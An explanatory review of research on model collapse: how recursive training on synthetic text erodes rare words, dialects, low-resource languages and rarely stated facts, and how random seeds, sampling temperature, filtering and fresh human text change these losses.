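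The amount lost also depends on how a system builds words. In the earlier *Lost in Translation* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way, 2019), the networks could not assemble words from smaller pieces. On similar French data, the transformer's type-token ratio fell by 63%, about twice as much as in the later experiment. A model that uses word pieces can also recover a missing form, for example by combining "président" and "-es" without having seen "présidentes".

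All these figures describe one pass through a translation system. Vanmassenhove's later paper cites the disappearance of "présidentes" as an example of the effects of iterative training, but no system in that experiment trained on another's output.

*Lost in Translation* included a second round of training, in which the French and Spanish training texts were machine-translated into English and new systems were trained to translate this synthetic English back. The type-token ratio of the output rose slightly in ten of twelve comparisons and fell in two, both with the transformer. This is only partly reassuring, because the new systems still learned to write French and Spanish from the original human texts. The evidence on recursive training that Vanmassenhove cites comes from general studies of model collapse, such as that of Shumailov and colleagues, not from these translation experiments.

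### Small languages have less human text

A smaller language can lose rare words because its corpus is small, even if it does not compete with a standard form. A word that people use once per million words occurs 1,000 times in a corpus of a billion words but only once in a corpus of a million, where neutral drift would probably remove it within a few generations. Synthetic text also becomes a large share of a small corpus sooner. Adding 10 million synthetic words to 10 million human ones makes half the corpus synthetic, whereas adding them to 10 billion makes only 0.1% synthetic.

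*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) argues on similar grounds that model collapse will reach low-resource communities first, meaning those with little online text and those without the money or computing power to collect data and train models. Schaeffer and colleagues' estimate that total collapse would take trillions of generations assumed web-scale data, which most languages do not have. Replacing the lost information also takes a lot of data. In a theoretical model that Jarvis and colleagues adopt, cutting a model's error to a tenth takes ten times as much data if all of it is clean, but a hundred times as much if 10% is synthetic.

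Jarvis and colleagues' data are much weaker than their argument. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of sentences in several languages, then added generated sentences to the sample. Perplexity fell in every language, and the distributions began to overlap. But a model can usually predict its own output easily, so adding that output would lower perplexity even if no language had lost anything. The largest shifts were in Swedish and Polish, which are far from the smallest languages online. The caption and main text also give different sample sizes, and Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary.

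There is better evidence that machine-written text already makes up a large share of the web text in some languages. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) examined 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, from web pages collected between 2017 and 2020. In the ten languages with the least text, each translated sentence appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Sentences that appeared in many languages were also worse translations, which suggests that machines had produced them. Thompson and colleagues conclude that much of the web text in lower-resource languages is machine translated, though they could not calculate the translated share for the 36 smallest languages.

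The selection of content was also narrow. Conversation or opinion made up 40% of the English sentences with versions in at least eight languages, compared with 23% of those with versions in only two. Smaller languages therefore received many translations of short, predictable English articles, most likely written to earn advertising revenue.

These web pages predate today's chatbots. More recently, volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. These estimates come from people who know the sites, but they describe only what is in the corpus and do not show what a model loses by training on it.

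The claim that smaller languages will collapse sooner is still a forecast. Jarvis and colleagues expect smaller languages to have a higher share of synthetic text than larger ones, because generating text is cheap. They accept that if the shares were equal, the damage might be similar, or even worse in large languages at first. They leave the effect of code-switching open. Words from a second language might push native words further into the tail, or they might be in the tail themselves and disappear first.

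In a related kind of training, smaller languages lose more than larger ones. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions to problems and training reinforces those that score well. The models increasingly reasoned in English instead of their starting language. The shift was small for Chinese and Japanese, moderate for Korean and severe for Thai and Ukrainian. Measures to prevent the shift partly worked but removed much of the gain in accuracy, so reasoning in English seems to have helped the models earn rewards. Plain recursive training has no such reward, so the same order might not appear there.

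### Filters that discard authentic writing

Developers filter web text to remove spam, abuse and, increasingly, synthetic text. A filter can speed up the loss of a dialect if it wrongly classifies unfamiliar language as low quality. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter discards 20% of dialect texts and 5% of standard ones in each round. A dialect that starts at 2% of the corpus drops to 1.7% after one round and 0.4% after ten, even if the models reproduce the dialect perfectly.

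Jarvis and colleagues describe how the creators of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of web text, discarded every sample that contained any of about 400 "bad words". This removed many slurs, but also texts by members of minorities who had reclaimed those words. Zaghouani cites research in which hate-speech detectors disproportionately flagged dialect features as toxic, and Kou and colleagues cite evidence that the models used to score answers in training rate African American English lower. Jarvis and colleagues warn that detectors of synthetic text may have a similar bias, but none of this work measures how much dialect such detectors would remove over several generations.

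The same bias makes dialects harder to study. Zaghouani notes that programs for labelling parts of speech are less accurate on dialect text, so a loss measured with a parser could partly be the parser's error. Zaghouani recommends using lists of dialect markers that speakers have checked. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) examines bias at different stages of building a language model, but involves no model training. It recommends collecting texts from native speakers instead of generating them with rules.

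An experiment on recursive training could start with a corpus in which 2% of the text is in dialect. Researchers would measure the share of places where a dialect form appears instead of its standard equivalent, so that a change of topic would not look like a loss of dialect. They could also include an equally small set of standard-language texts on an unusual subject. If the dialect disappeared while the unusual subject survived, competition with the standard form would be a more likely cause than rarity.

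## Rarely stated facts

When a model replaces a dialect form with a standard one, the sentence keeps its meaning. When it replaces a person's home town, the sentence reads just as well but is false. Suppose a human corpus contains a single sentence about a village doctor, "Ann Holt lives in Leeds". Later generations can fail on this fact in three ways:

- **Missing:** they never mention where Ann Holt lives.
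- **Replaced:** they write that Ann Holt lives in York, which was never true.
- **Outdated:** they write "Leeds" after Ann Holt has moved to Bristol.

The usual measures of a corpus decline when a fact is missing, but not when a wrong one replaces it. If "York" replaces "Leeds", the corpus has as many words and sentence structures as before, and rare-word coverage still counts "Holt" as present.

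### Why the sentences survive

Every sentence in a corpus is an example of English grammar, but only one says that Ann Holt comes from Leeds. A model can also work out the grammar of a new sentence from thousands of similar ones, whereas it can't infer Holt's home town from her name. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls this the difference between *systematic* facts, which follow from rules, and *arbitrary* facts, which a model has to learn from examples.

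*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower limit on how often models get such facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a base model whose probabilities fit that text well should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. When many facts occur only once, many equally rare ones are probably missing from the text. For each birthday the model hasn't learned, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns, so models rarely make spelling mistakes. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, simulations by Miao and Kearns (2026) support the predicted link between facts that occur once and errors.

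This limit applies to a single round of training. In recursive training, an invented birthday goes into the next corpus, where it looks like a true one that occurs once. The number of birthdays in the corpus could therefore stay the same while fewer and fewer of them are correct.

### A world of 2,000 invented people

Real facts are hard to study this way because a pretrained model may already have read them many times. Le therefore invented 2,000 people with random names and assigned each to one of 50 cities. The "human" text consisted of sentences from 16 templates, such as "X lives in Y" and "X took the train back to Y". How often each person appeared followed Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, which gives the 200 most common people 72% of all mentions and the 1,000 least common 8%. Each of those 1,000 appeared about once per corpus, and each of the 800 in between appeared a few times.

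OPT-125m trained on 4,000 blocks of 64 tokens in each of ten generations. Le gave it openings such as "X lives in" and recorded which of the 50 cities it assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The test always produces a city, so it can be used to identify outdated facts but not to distinguish missing facts from replaced ones. A first model trained only on true sentences gave the correct city for 99% of the common people, 65% of the middle group and 31% of the rarest.

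When nobody moved and 30% of each corpus was fresh text, restarted models had 19% accuracy on the facts in generations 6 to 10, compared with 55% for models trained only on fresh text. Accuracy for the 200 common people barely declined, and because they are a tenth of the population, they account for about 10 of the 19 percentage points. Accuracy for the other 1,800 people was therefore about 10%, compared with about 50% in the fully fresh series. With only 10% fresh text, overall accuracy was 11%, about what a model would score by answering correctly for the 200 common people and guessing the rest.

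The synthetic text may not account for the whole gap, because the series with 30% fresh text also had less than a third as many new true sentences to learn from in each generation. A series trained on those sentences alone would show how much of the loss this explains, but the experiment did not include one.

Models that inherited the previous generation's weights did much better, at 65% accuracy, because each generation added the facts it read to those it had inherited. Fully fresh training reached 55%, but the comparison is probably uneven. The fully fresh series stayed close to first-generation accuracy (51% across the three groups), which suggests that it restarted each time and could not accumulate facts.

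### When the facts change

In other series, each person moved to a new city between generations with a set probability. These are the results with 30% fresh text:

| Chance of moving per generation | Restart: correct | Restart: outdated | Inherit: correct | Inherit: outdated | Fully fresh: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
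| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

Models that inherited weights always retained more facts than models that did not, but their lead shrank from 46 points to 16 as people moved more often. They also gave more outdated answers, because the inherited weights preserved facts that were no longer true along with those that still were.

Some of the outdated answers are probably guesses. At the highest rate, a person has had about three earlier cities by generation 8, so a random wrong answer would name one of them about 6% of the time. The restarted models were wrong about 88% of people, so guessing could produce 5 to 6 of their 8 percentage points of outdated answers, but only about 5 of the inheriting models' 21. The evidence that models retain outdated facts is therefore strong for the inheriting models and fairly weak for the restarted ones.

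### A formula for what remains

Le describes the process with a recursion:

q(t+1) = φ + (1 − φ) σ (1 − u) q(t)

Here q(t) is the share of facts that generation t can reproduce correctly, φ is the chance that the next generation learns a fact from fresh text alone, σ is the chance that synthetic text passes on a fact that generation t can reproduce, and u is the chance that a fact changes between generations.

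As an invented case, let φ be 0.10, σ 0.50 and u zero, and suppose that the first model knows 60% of the facts. The next one knows

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.37

or 37%. The two after that know 27% and 22%, and the share levels off at 18%. If a fifth of the facts change per generation, it levels off at 16%. Without any fresh text, φ is zero and the share halves every generation until nothing is left.

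A second formula gives the share of outdated facts, z:

z(t+1) = (1 − φ) σ (u q(t) + z(t))

In the example where a fifth of the facts change, about 3% become outdated, and most of the rest are missing or replaced. If synthetic text passed on every fact perfectly (σ = 1), the models would have about 36% of the facts correct and 64% outdated. Better copying would therefore prevent facts from going missing or being replaced, but make outdated facts much more common.

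Le estimated φ and σ from restarted series in which nobody moved, then used them to predict the results of series in which people moved. For the middle group, the predictions were off by an average of 2.3 points for correct answers and 1.5 points for outdated ones. For the rarest group, the average errors were 0.9 and 2.5 points. An error of 2.5 points is large because restarted models gave outdated answers for only 2% to 8% of all people. The formula also does not account for lucky guesses.

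The formula failed for the 200 common people, with errors of up to 70 points. Accuracy on these people hardly fell when nobody moved, so very different values of φ and σ fitted equally well. The formula also described inheriting models poorly, because these models store facts in their weights as well as in the text.

### Fluent but wrong

The answer in Le's test is a single city, so the test doesn't measure fluency. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured both fluency and factual accuracy. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a chat model with 1 billion weights, on Wikipedia text that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic. After each generation, they gave the model 100 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, in each of five subjects: global facts, world religions, geography, US history and world history.

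The decline can be divided into three stages. In Stage A, the model answers reliably. In Stage B, it still answers confidently and in the right form, but more of its answers are wrong. In Stage C, accuracy falls to 28% or less, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the output becomes incoherent. When 25% of the training text was synthetic, Stage B began only in later generations. At 50%, it began around the middle generations, and at 100%, it began early and was followed by Stage C.

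One question asked about Spanish aims in the Americas. With 25% synthetic text, the model chose the right answer at generation 4, but by generation 6 it assigned a probability of 0.94 to a wrong one. With 50%, it already assigned a probability of 0.93 to a wrong answer at generation 4. With 100%, the output at generation 4 was no longer an answer and contained the phrase "a brutal and brutal spectacle".

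This example is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks. The question comes with a historical passage, so it tests reading as well as memory. The series with 100% synthetic text also starts with a wrong answer at generation 0, which is supposed to be the same unmodified model in all three series. Nobody knows how often the facts in these questions occurred in Gemma's pretraining text, so the results don't show whether rarely stated facts disappeared first.

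Measured accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. When Keisha and colleagues tested models trained on 50% synthetic text on US history, accuracy averaged 72% with short-answer prompts, 58% with ordinary multiple choice and 41% when the prompt included solved examples. Accuracy collapsed at generation 8 with short answers and at generation 6 with solved examples. A model can therefore fail a question because it can no longer handle the format, even if it can still answer a differently worded question about the same subject.

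Fluency also declined. With only synthetic text, a continuation at generation 8 kept repeating "of the neighboring kingdoms", and by generation 15 the text had broken down into symbols. Coherence scores fell at all three shares of synthetic text, though more slowly at the lower ones. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the general claim that "surface fluency is the last thing to go", but the cited work supports that claim only for mixtures of human and synthetic text. *SynthSentry*'s own experiments involve no recursive training.

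Keisha and colleagues also repeated the series with Wikipedia passages about religion and tested the model on world religions. Accuracy fell by 0.05 points per generation, compared with 0.84 for general Wikipedia text. The decline may have been slower because the religious passages kept restating the tested facts or related ones, but the researchers did not count how many test answers the passages contained.

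### Longer medical answers with fewer correct names

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion weights to answer questions about medical abstracts. They then trained three further generations, each continuing from the previous generation's weights. One series trained on the previous model's answers, while a control series trained on the original human answers.

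In the larger model, synthetic training lengthened the average answer from 42 to 60 words. A score for naming the same diseases as the human answer fell by 13 points but rose by 1 in the control. The share of disease and chemical names that also appeared in the abstract fell by 24 points but rose by 9 in the control. The smaller model showed the same pattern, with smaller differences from its control on both scores.

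The answers did not become more repetitive, but the decoding settings blocked any repeated sequence of three tokens, so this is poor evidence that fluency survived. The disease score falls both when a model omits a correct name and when it adds a wrong one, so a lower score could mean either missing facts or replaced ones. A name that isn't in the abstract may still be medically correct.

### Recall, grammar, reasoning and mathematics

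*FORTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of facts with other abilities. The paper tests a new training method, but the results below are for its standard method. The experiments used two models of about 1 billion weights, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two corpora, one of Wikipedia articles and one that also included everyday reasoning and mathematics problems. In each of five rounds, the current model rewrote all earlier text, the researchers added a new batch of human text, and the model continued training on both.

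The factual recall test uses pairs of sentences based on the training text. After an introduction to a Slayer album, for example, the model has to give a higher probability to a statement that it was the band's second collaboration with its producer than to one saying it was the first. The grammar test, BLiMP, also uses pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible of four endings to an everyday scene, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

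Guessing scores 50% on the first two tests and 25% on HellaSwag, so the raw scores aren't directly comparable. The percentages in brackets show how much each model's advantage over guessing shrank.

| Model and corpus | Facts from the first batch | Grammar | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wikipedia | 80 → 64 (−53%) | 75 → 63 (−47%) | 59 → 46 (−38%) |
| Gemma, Wikipedia | 79 → 65 (−47%) | 71 → 61 (−47%) | 64 → 52 (−30%) |
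| Llama, mixed corpus | 83 → 66 (−51%) | 76 → 72 (−16%) | 63 → 52 (−29%) |
| Gemma, mixed corpus | 82 → 68 (−44%) | 73 → 71 (−9%) | 65 → 53 (−29%) |

Factual recall always declined more than reasoning. It also declined much more than grammar on the mixed corpus, but on Wikipedia it declined only slightly more than grammar or by the same amount. The timing also differed between the two corpora. After three rounds on Wikipedia, Llama had lost 50% of its advantage in grammar but only 30% in facts. After a single round on the mixed corpus, it had lost 25% of its advantage in facts but only 4% in grammar.

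Mathematics can't be placed in the order of disappearance because both models were so poor at it from the start that their scores had little room to fall. On the mixed corpus, Llama solved 8.1% of the problems at the start, 9.3% after three rounds and 5.9% after five. Gemma went from 6.2% to 3.9%, with a similar rise in between.

The average score for facts from all batches would have hidden the loss. For Llama on Wikipedia, that average rose from 64% to 69% because every round added a batch with new facts. The new batches also give grammar an advantage in the comparison, because each contains thousands of new examples of correct English but may not mention the Slayer album again.

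### Facts before words, or after?

Every occurrence of "Ann Holt lives in Leeds" is also an occurrence of "Holt" and "Leeds", so the sentence is at most as common as its rarest word. A fact therefore can't outlast the words needed to state it, but, like an idiom, it can disappear while those words survive in other sentences. This doesn't show that facts are more easily lost than other equally rare items.

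Le's experiments with OPT-125m show no single order of loss. Models that inherited the previous generation's weights preserved facts but did worse on rare words than models restarted from the pretrained weights. This is probably because OPT's pretraining text contained the rare words but not the invented people in the facts, so restarting restores the words but erases what the model learned about the people. Real facts that occur in the pretraining text may behave more like the rare words.

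The tests also differ in strictness. If a model's probability for "Leeds" falls from 0.40 to 0.25 while "York" rises to 0.30, the fact counts as lost. A rare word can lose as much probability and still count as covered. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues say the evidence is fragmented because of such differences in measures and scope, and they are developing a common framework for these experiments.

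A fair comparison would follow words, facts and grammatical forms in the same series of models, with items of equal frequency. Researchers could add invented examples to a human corpus, each appearing in 1, 3, 10 or 100 sentences. One set might be home towns, another new nouns, and a third new verbs with regular or irregular past tenses. Any fresh text would have to repeat all the sets equally often or not at all. For every set, researchers could have the model choose between a correct and an incorrect sentence.

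If frequency alone determined the order, all the sets would decline together. If home towns and irregular verbs declined faster than regular verbs, the more likely cause would be that no pattern helps the model reconstruct them. Researchers should also let the models write freely. Counting how often they mention each invented person would detect missing facts, and checking how many of those sentences name the right town would detect replaced ones.

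## How sampling, filtering and human text change the losses

In Le's experiments, restarting each generation from the pretrained weights protected rare words, while inheriting the previous generation's weights protected facts. The order in which properties disappeared therefore depended partly on the design of the experiment. Researchers have also varied the random seed, the decoding settings, the filter and the amount of human text, and some of these choices matter more than they seem to.

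### A random seed that makes models repeat themselves

A computer generates its random numbers from a starting number, the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Researchers often fix the seed so others can reproduce their results. In *Break Step*, Yangze Liu and Han showed that a fixed seed can by itself cause a rapid loss of variety.

They generated text with vLLM, a program that runs a language model on many prompts at once. To pick a token, vLLM draws a random positive number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number, and chooses the token with the highest result. Here is an example with invented random numbers for "She looked out of the":

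| Token | Probability | Random number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| window | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| door | 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| porthole | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The method picks "door" because its number is so low. With new numbers each time, it picks every token with exactly the probability the model gives it. But if all the prompts share a seed, "door" gets the same low number at the same position in every text, so it is picked wherever it is a reasonably likely next word. Suppose a token has a probability of 5% in many contexts, and only one draw in 20 would be lower than its number at some position. It would then appear at that position in about 38% of the texts. In one batch from StableLM-2-1.6B, 262 of 800 texts had the word "in" at the same position, compared with about five expected from its frequency at other positions.

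Recursive training can amplify these coincidences:

1. The model continues 4,200 prompts with one shared seed, so certain words and phrases turn up at the same position in unrelated texts.
2. The researchers fine-tune the original model on 2,100 of the texts, which makes those phrases more probable.
3. The new model writes with the same seed. The same tokens get the same low numbers at the same positions, and because they are now more probable, they win in more texts.

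The phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts at generation 0, 16 at generation 1, 577 at generation 2 and all 800 at generation 3. A quality filter did not stop this because it evaluated each text separately and so missed repetition across texts.

Yangze Liu and Han compared four rules to find out whether the problem was sharing the seed or reusing it. They measured distinct-4, the share of four-word sequences that are different from one another, at generations 0 and 3.

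| Seed | Same for all prompts | Same in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed throughout | yes | yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| New shared seed each generation | yes | no | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| Separate seed per prompt, reused | no | yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| Separate seed per prompt, always new | no | no | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

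Seven of the eight models tested collapsed, but only when the seed was both shared and reused across generations. Their scores fell to between 0.045 and 0.38, whereas with separate seeds all seven stayed at or above 0.98. Changing the shared seed every generation did not fully prevent the problem. Over eight generations, one phrase still spread to 15% of StableLM-3B's texts and another to 30% of Minitron-4B's.

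The repetition also becomes part of the model's weights. When the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B generated texts with separate seeds, distinct-4 recovered to 0.82, but the phrase that had filled every earlier text still appeared in 46% of the new ones.

### Incoherent text with a high score

With separate seeds, five of the eight models changed slowly. After three generations, their text was somewhat harder for another model, GPT-2 Large, to predict, with perplexity about 1.3 to 2 times its starting value.

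The other three models became incoherent. Granite-3.3-2B was producing jumbled words by generation 2, and 93% of its texts contained a long run of symbols by generation 3. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B drifted more slowly into lists of words and sudden changes of language. Yet distinct-4 was at least 0.98 for all three, because each text was a different jumble. A researcher relying on this score would conclude that the models had lost almost nothing. Two decoding penalties on repeated tokens probably also helped keep the score close to 1.

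### Have seeds distorted published results?

Yangze Liu and Han audited the pipeline that Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) used to fine-tune Gemma-2-27B in *Collapse or Thrive*. Its script sends 64 identical empty prompts at a time with one seed and requests 64 texts for each prompt. When Yangze Liu and Han ran the same request on a small substitute model, they got 64 copies each of 64 different texts, instead of 4,096 different texts.

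The data released with the paper show a similar pattern. In one set of 12,531 texts, only 907 are distinct, and about three quarters of the set is texts that occur 54 to 60 times each. The audit doesn't show how much this duplication affected the paper's conclusions. It also covers only this pipeline, so nobody knows how many other reports of rapid collapse have the same cause. Studies that use the standard generation function from Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and software, avoid this problem because the function draws separate random numbers for each text in a batch.

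### Temperature changes the speed

At temperature 0.7, reusing a shared seed made almost no difference to the two StableLM models over six generations. Yangze Liu and Han suggest that a lower temperature leaves fewer tokens with moderate probabilities, which are the ones a favorable random number can cause to be chosen.

But the lower temperature caused a separate, slower loss. With separate seeds, StableLM-2-1.6B's distinct-4 fell from 0.991 to 0.945 in five generations, whereas at temperature 1.0 it stayed at 0.999. The most common repeated phrase was now an ordinary English one, "in addition to being", which appeared in 2% of the texts at generation 1 and 6% at generation 3. The same model can therefore seem to lose phrases quickly, slowly or not at all, depending on its seed and temperature.

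Dongxin Guo and colleagues also varied the temperature, in their ten-generation series with LLaMA-2:

| Result at generation 10 | Start | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Compositional systematicity | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Variety of constructions (entropy in bits) | – | 2.61 | 3.14 | 3.52 |

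Lower temperatures made the changes larger but did not reverse any of them. Even at temperature 1.0, the share of verb forms that were not regular fell from 38% to 19%. Systematicity rose and then fell at all three temperatures, peaking at generation 2, 3 or 4. Training on a tenth as many passages also brought the peak forward, to generation 1 or 2. Whether systematicity is still rising at generation 3 therefore depends on the settings.

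### Does structural depth matter at every setting?

Ming Liu repeated the recursive loop for five generations with other decoding settings. With unrestricted sampling (temperature 1.0 and no excluded tokens), level-2 features such as passives and questions fell by 26.5%, while features at levels 0 and 1, such as connectives and simple coordination, fell by about 11%. With narrow sampling (temperature 0.7, nucleus 0.9 and top-k 50), nearly every feature declined, and Liu describes the decline as uniform.

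The result for unrestricted sampling is some of the best evidence for the depth account. This kind of sampling reproduces a model's own frequencies on average, so decoding can't have made the deeper features rarer. The models must have learned to use them less, although a drift towards one genre could also have that effect. But levels 0 and 1 declined equally, so the result supports a division between clause-level features and simpler ones more than a steady gradient.

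In the main GPT-2 series, surface (level-0) features grew by 25% on average over ten generations, but they did not grow under either narrow or unrestricted sampling. Ming Liu argues that the growth depends on random sampling and disappears when narrow sampling removes the randomness. If so, unrestricted sampling should have encouraged growth, since it is more random than the original settings, but level-0 features declined there too.

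The surface features may also have stopped growing because Ming Liu left out the repetition penalty. The original recipe included it, but the description of the unrestricted test doesn't mention it.

### Filters that favour likely text

Developers rarely train on everything a model generates. They often keep the texts to which a model assigns the highest probability, assuming that unlikely texts contain more errors.

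Le tested filtering with OPT-125m, which wrote twice as many blocks of text as the next generation needed. In one series, the next generation trained on the half that the current model found most likely, and in another it trained on a random half. After ten generations, rare-word coverage was 0.05 with the likeliest half and 0.57 with the random half, close to the 0.59 without any filter. Nearly all the rare words therefore disappeared because the unlikely text was discarded, not because half the text was. The model's own writing also became much more repetitive, with 267 different three-word sequences per 1,000 words compared with 940.

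A rare word lowers the average log-probability of the text that contains it. If two ten-word sentences differ only in their last word, "window" (probability 0.60) in one and "porthole" (0.08) in the other, the second scores lower by an average of 0.2 nats per word. When filters favor likelier text, even small disadvantages like this compound over generations. If a filter keeps half of all texts in each generation but only a quarter of those that mention a porthole, the word's frequency halves each time and falls to about a thousandth of its original level after ten generations.

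Filtering by similarity to human text also reduced coverage. Le filtered the output of the Darwin trigram models by the probability that a model of human text assigned to it, and separately by how many word sequences it shared with human text. After 12 generations, coverage was 0.02 with the first filter and 0.03 with the second, compared with 0.20 without a filter. Both filters still favored common wording. Filtering by the trigram model's own probabilities did not reduce coverage (0.24), which Le attributes to trigram models ranking whole lines less sharply than transformers do.

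Yanzhu Guo and colleagues found a similar effect with a filter for grammatical acceptability. In each generation, they discarded the 20% of synthetic stories that scored lowest on a classifier trained on linguists' judgments of English sentences. Distinct-3 and syntactic diversity then fell considerably faster. They explain that quality filters tend to favour common, less inventive writing. They tested the filter only on stories, and did not include a series that discarded a random 20% for comparison.

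### A filter with the opposite effect

Dongxin Guo and colleagues filtered by usefulness instead. LLaMA-2-13B, a larger model than the 7-billion-weight models that wrote the text, scored each passage on three tasks. It tested whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether the statements in it were consistent, and whether its meaning survived in a summary. The next generation trained on the 70% with the highest scores. These are the results for LLaMA-2 at generation 10:

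| | No filter | Random 70% | Task-based 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of regular verb forms (start: 0.62) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Variety of constructions (bits) | 3.14 | 3.21 | 4.28 |
| Compositional systematicity (start: 0.41) | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The task-based filter reduced the decline in irregular verb forms from 42.7% to 15.3%. German and Turkish verbs also became regular more slowly with this filter. Random filtering made no significant difference to any measure, so the benefit came from the choice of passages rather than their smaller number.

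To explain why this filter preserved variety when the others reduced it, Le suggests asking where each filter gets its information. Filters for likelihood and acceptability mostly score text by how closely it resembles other text, so rare wording tends to score lower. A task-based filter can give an unusual sentence a high score if it conveys something specific. Dongxin Guo and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.23) between a passage's score and its similarity to the scoring model's own writing. When they replaced that model with Flan-T5-XL, which is from a different family, systematicity ended at almost the same level (0.47).

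This explanation works better for constructions than for verbs. "She wringed the cloth" answers a question about the cloth just as well as "she wrung the cloth". The scoring model may have given lower scores to passages with nonstandard forms. If so, the filter worked partly by adding information about standard English from a larger model. Scoring pairs of passages that differ only in whether they use "wrung" or "wringed" would test this.

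The evidence for task-based filtering also comes from one study. Le expects filters that reward high scores to narrow a model's output even when they improve its quality, but did not test one. Nobody has measured rare-word coverage with a task-based filter, or irregular verbs with a likelihood filter. The studies therefore conflict most clearly over sentence structure, whose variety fell faster with the acceptability filter and more slowly with the task-based one.

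### How much human text preserves rare words

Adding fresh human text reduces the losses more directly. Le varied its share in two settings, the trigram models that started from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (12 generations) and OPT-125m restarted on Wikipedia text (10 generations):

| Fresh human text | Coverage, Darwin | Coverage from the fresh part alone, Darwin | Growth in perplexity, Darwin | Coverage, OPT-125m |
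|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | – | 7.7-fold | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.15 | 2.8-fold | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.6-fold | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.3-fold | 0.89 |
| All past data kept | 1.00 | – | 1.3-fold | – |

The first 10% had the largest effect. That much Darwin text contained only 0.15 of the starting coverage, but total coverage rose by 0.29 because words reintroduced by fresh text can survive several generations of copying. A neutral drift calculation that included the fresh text predicted the final coverage of every trigram series to within 0.01.

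Keeping all past data gets a perfect score on this measure because a corpus that still contains the original text can't lose any of its words, whatever text the model generates. The growth in perplexity is better evidence about the model, and by that measure keeping everything worked about as well as using 50% fresh text.

Models need more human text when the subject of that text keeps changing. Le trained trigram models on a window of text that moved through books by Darwin and Melville. To reach 80% of the coverage of an entirely human corpus, the models needed about 30% fresh text when the window stood still and about 45% when its contents changed completely in every generation.

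Facts were harder to preserve than words. With 50% fresh text, restarted OPT-125m models had 32% accuracy on Le's invented facts, compared with 55% for models trained entirely on fresh text. At the same 50% share, coverage of rare words was 0.89. The two measures are only roughly comparable, because coverage includes words that the human text supplied directly, while accuracy measures what the model learned.

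### Why other studies found a smaller benefit

Yanzhu Guo and colleagues found that fresh human text only slightly slowed the decline in their stories. They set aside 60% of the human stories, used the other 40% for the synthetic part, and added a sixth of the reserved stories in each generation. If they used all the synthetic stories, about a fifth of each training corpus was fresh. In Le's earlier work, 10% fresh text more than doubled the coverage of the Darwin models.

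The results differ partly because Le counted words in the training corpus, including the fresh text, whereas Yanzhu Guo and colleagues analysed only what the model wrote.

Decoding is another likely reason. Le used pure sampling, but the story models wrote at temperature 0.7 with nucleus sampling at 0.9, which removes improbable words again in every generation. In an invented example, each model learns the frequency of a construction correctly, but decoding removes a tenth of its occurrences. After six generations without human text, 53% of the original frequency remains in the model's output. With 20% fresh human text, 69% remains, and the frequency eventually levels off at 64% instead of recovering fully, because decoding keeps removing occurrences in each generation.

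Briesch and colleagues, working with logical expressions, compared replacing all the training data in each cycle with keeping or adding other data. How fast variety declined depended on the share of generated text. Fresh data slowed the decline but did not stop it. The experiments used a sampling temperature of 0.8, which favors likely outputs and may have contributed to the decline here too.

Using more human text does not always reduce the losses. In Kovač and colleagues' experiments on Wikipedia paragraphs, models trained on intermediate shares of synthetic text lost more than those trained on the highest shares.

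### Which orders survive a change of conditions

| Order or change | Held with | Changed or disappeared with |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words disappear before common ones | trigram models, a character transformer and OPT-125m; 0–50% fresh text | no tested condition, though the size of the loss varied greatly |
| Irregular verb forms give way to regular ones | three temperatures, three filters, three languages | one of Ming Liu's models, Pythia-1.4B |
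| Clause-level features decline more than simpler ones | unrestricted sampling | narrow sampling |
| Connectives and other surface features grow | the original decoding recipe | unrestricted and narrow sampling |
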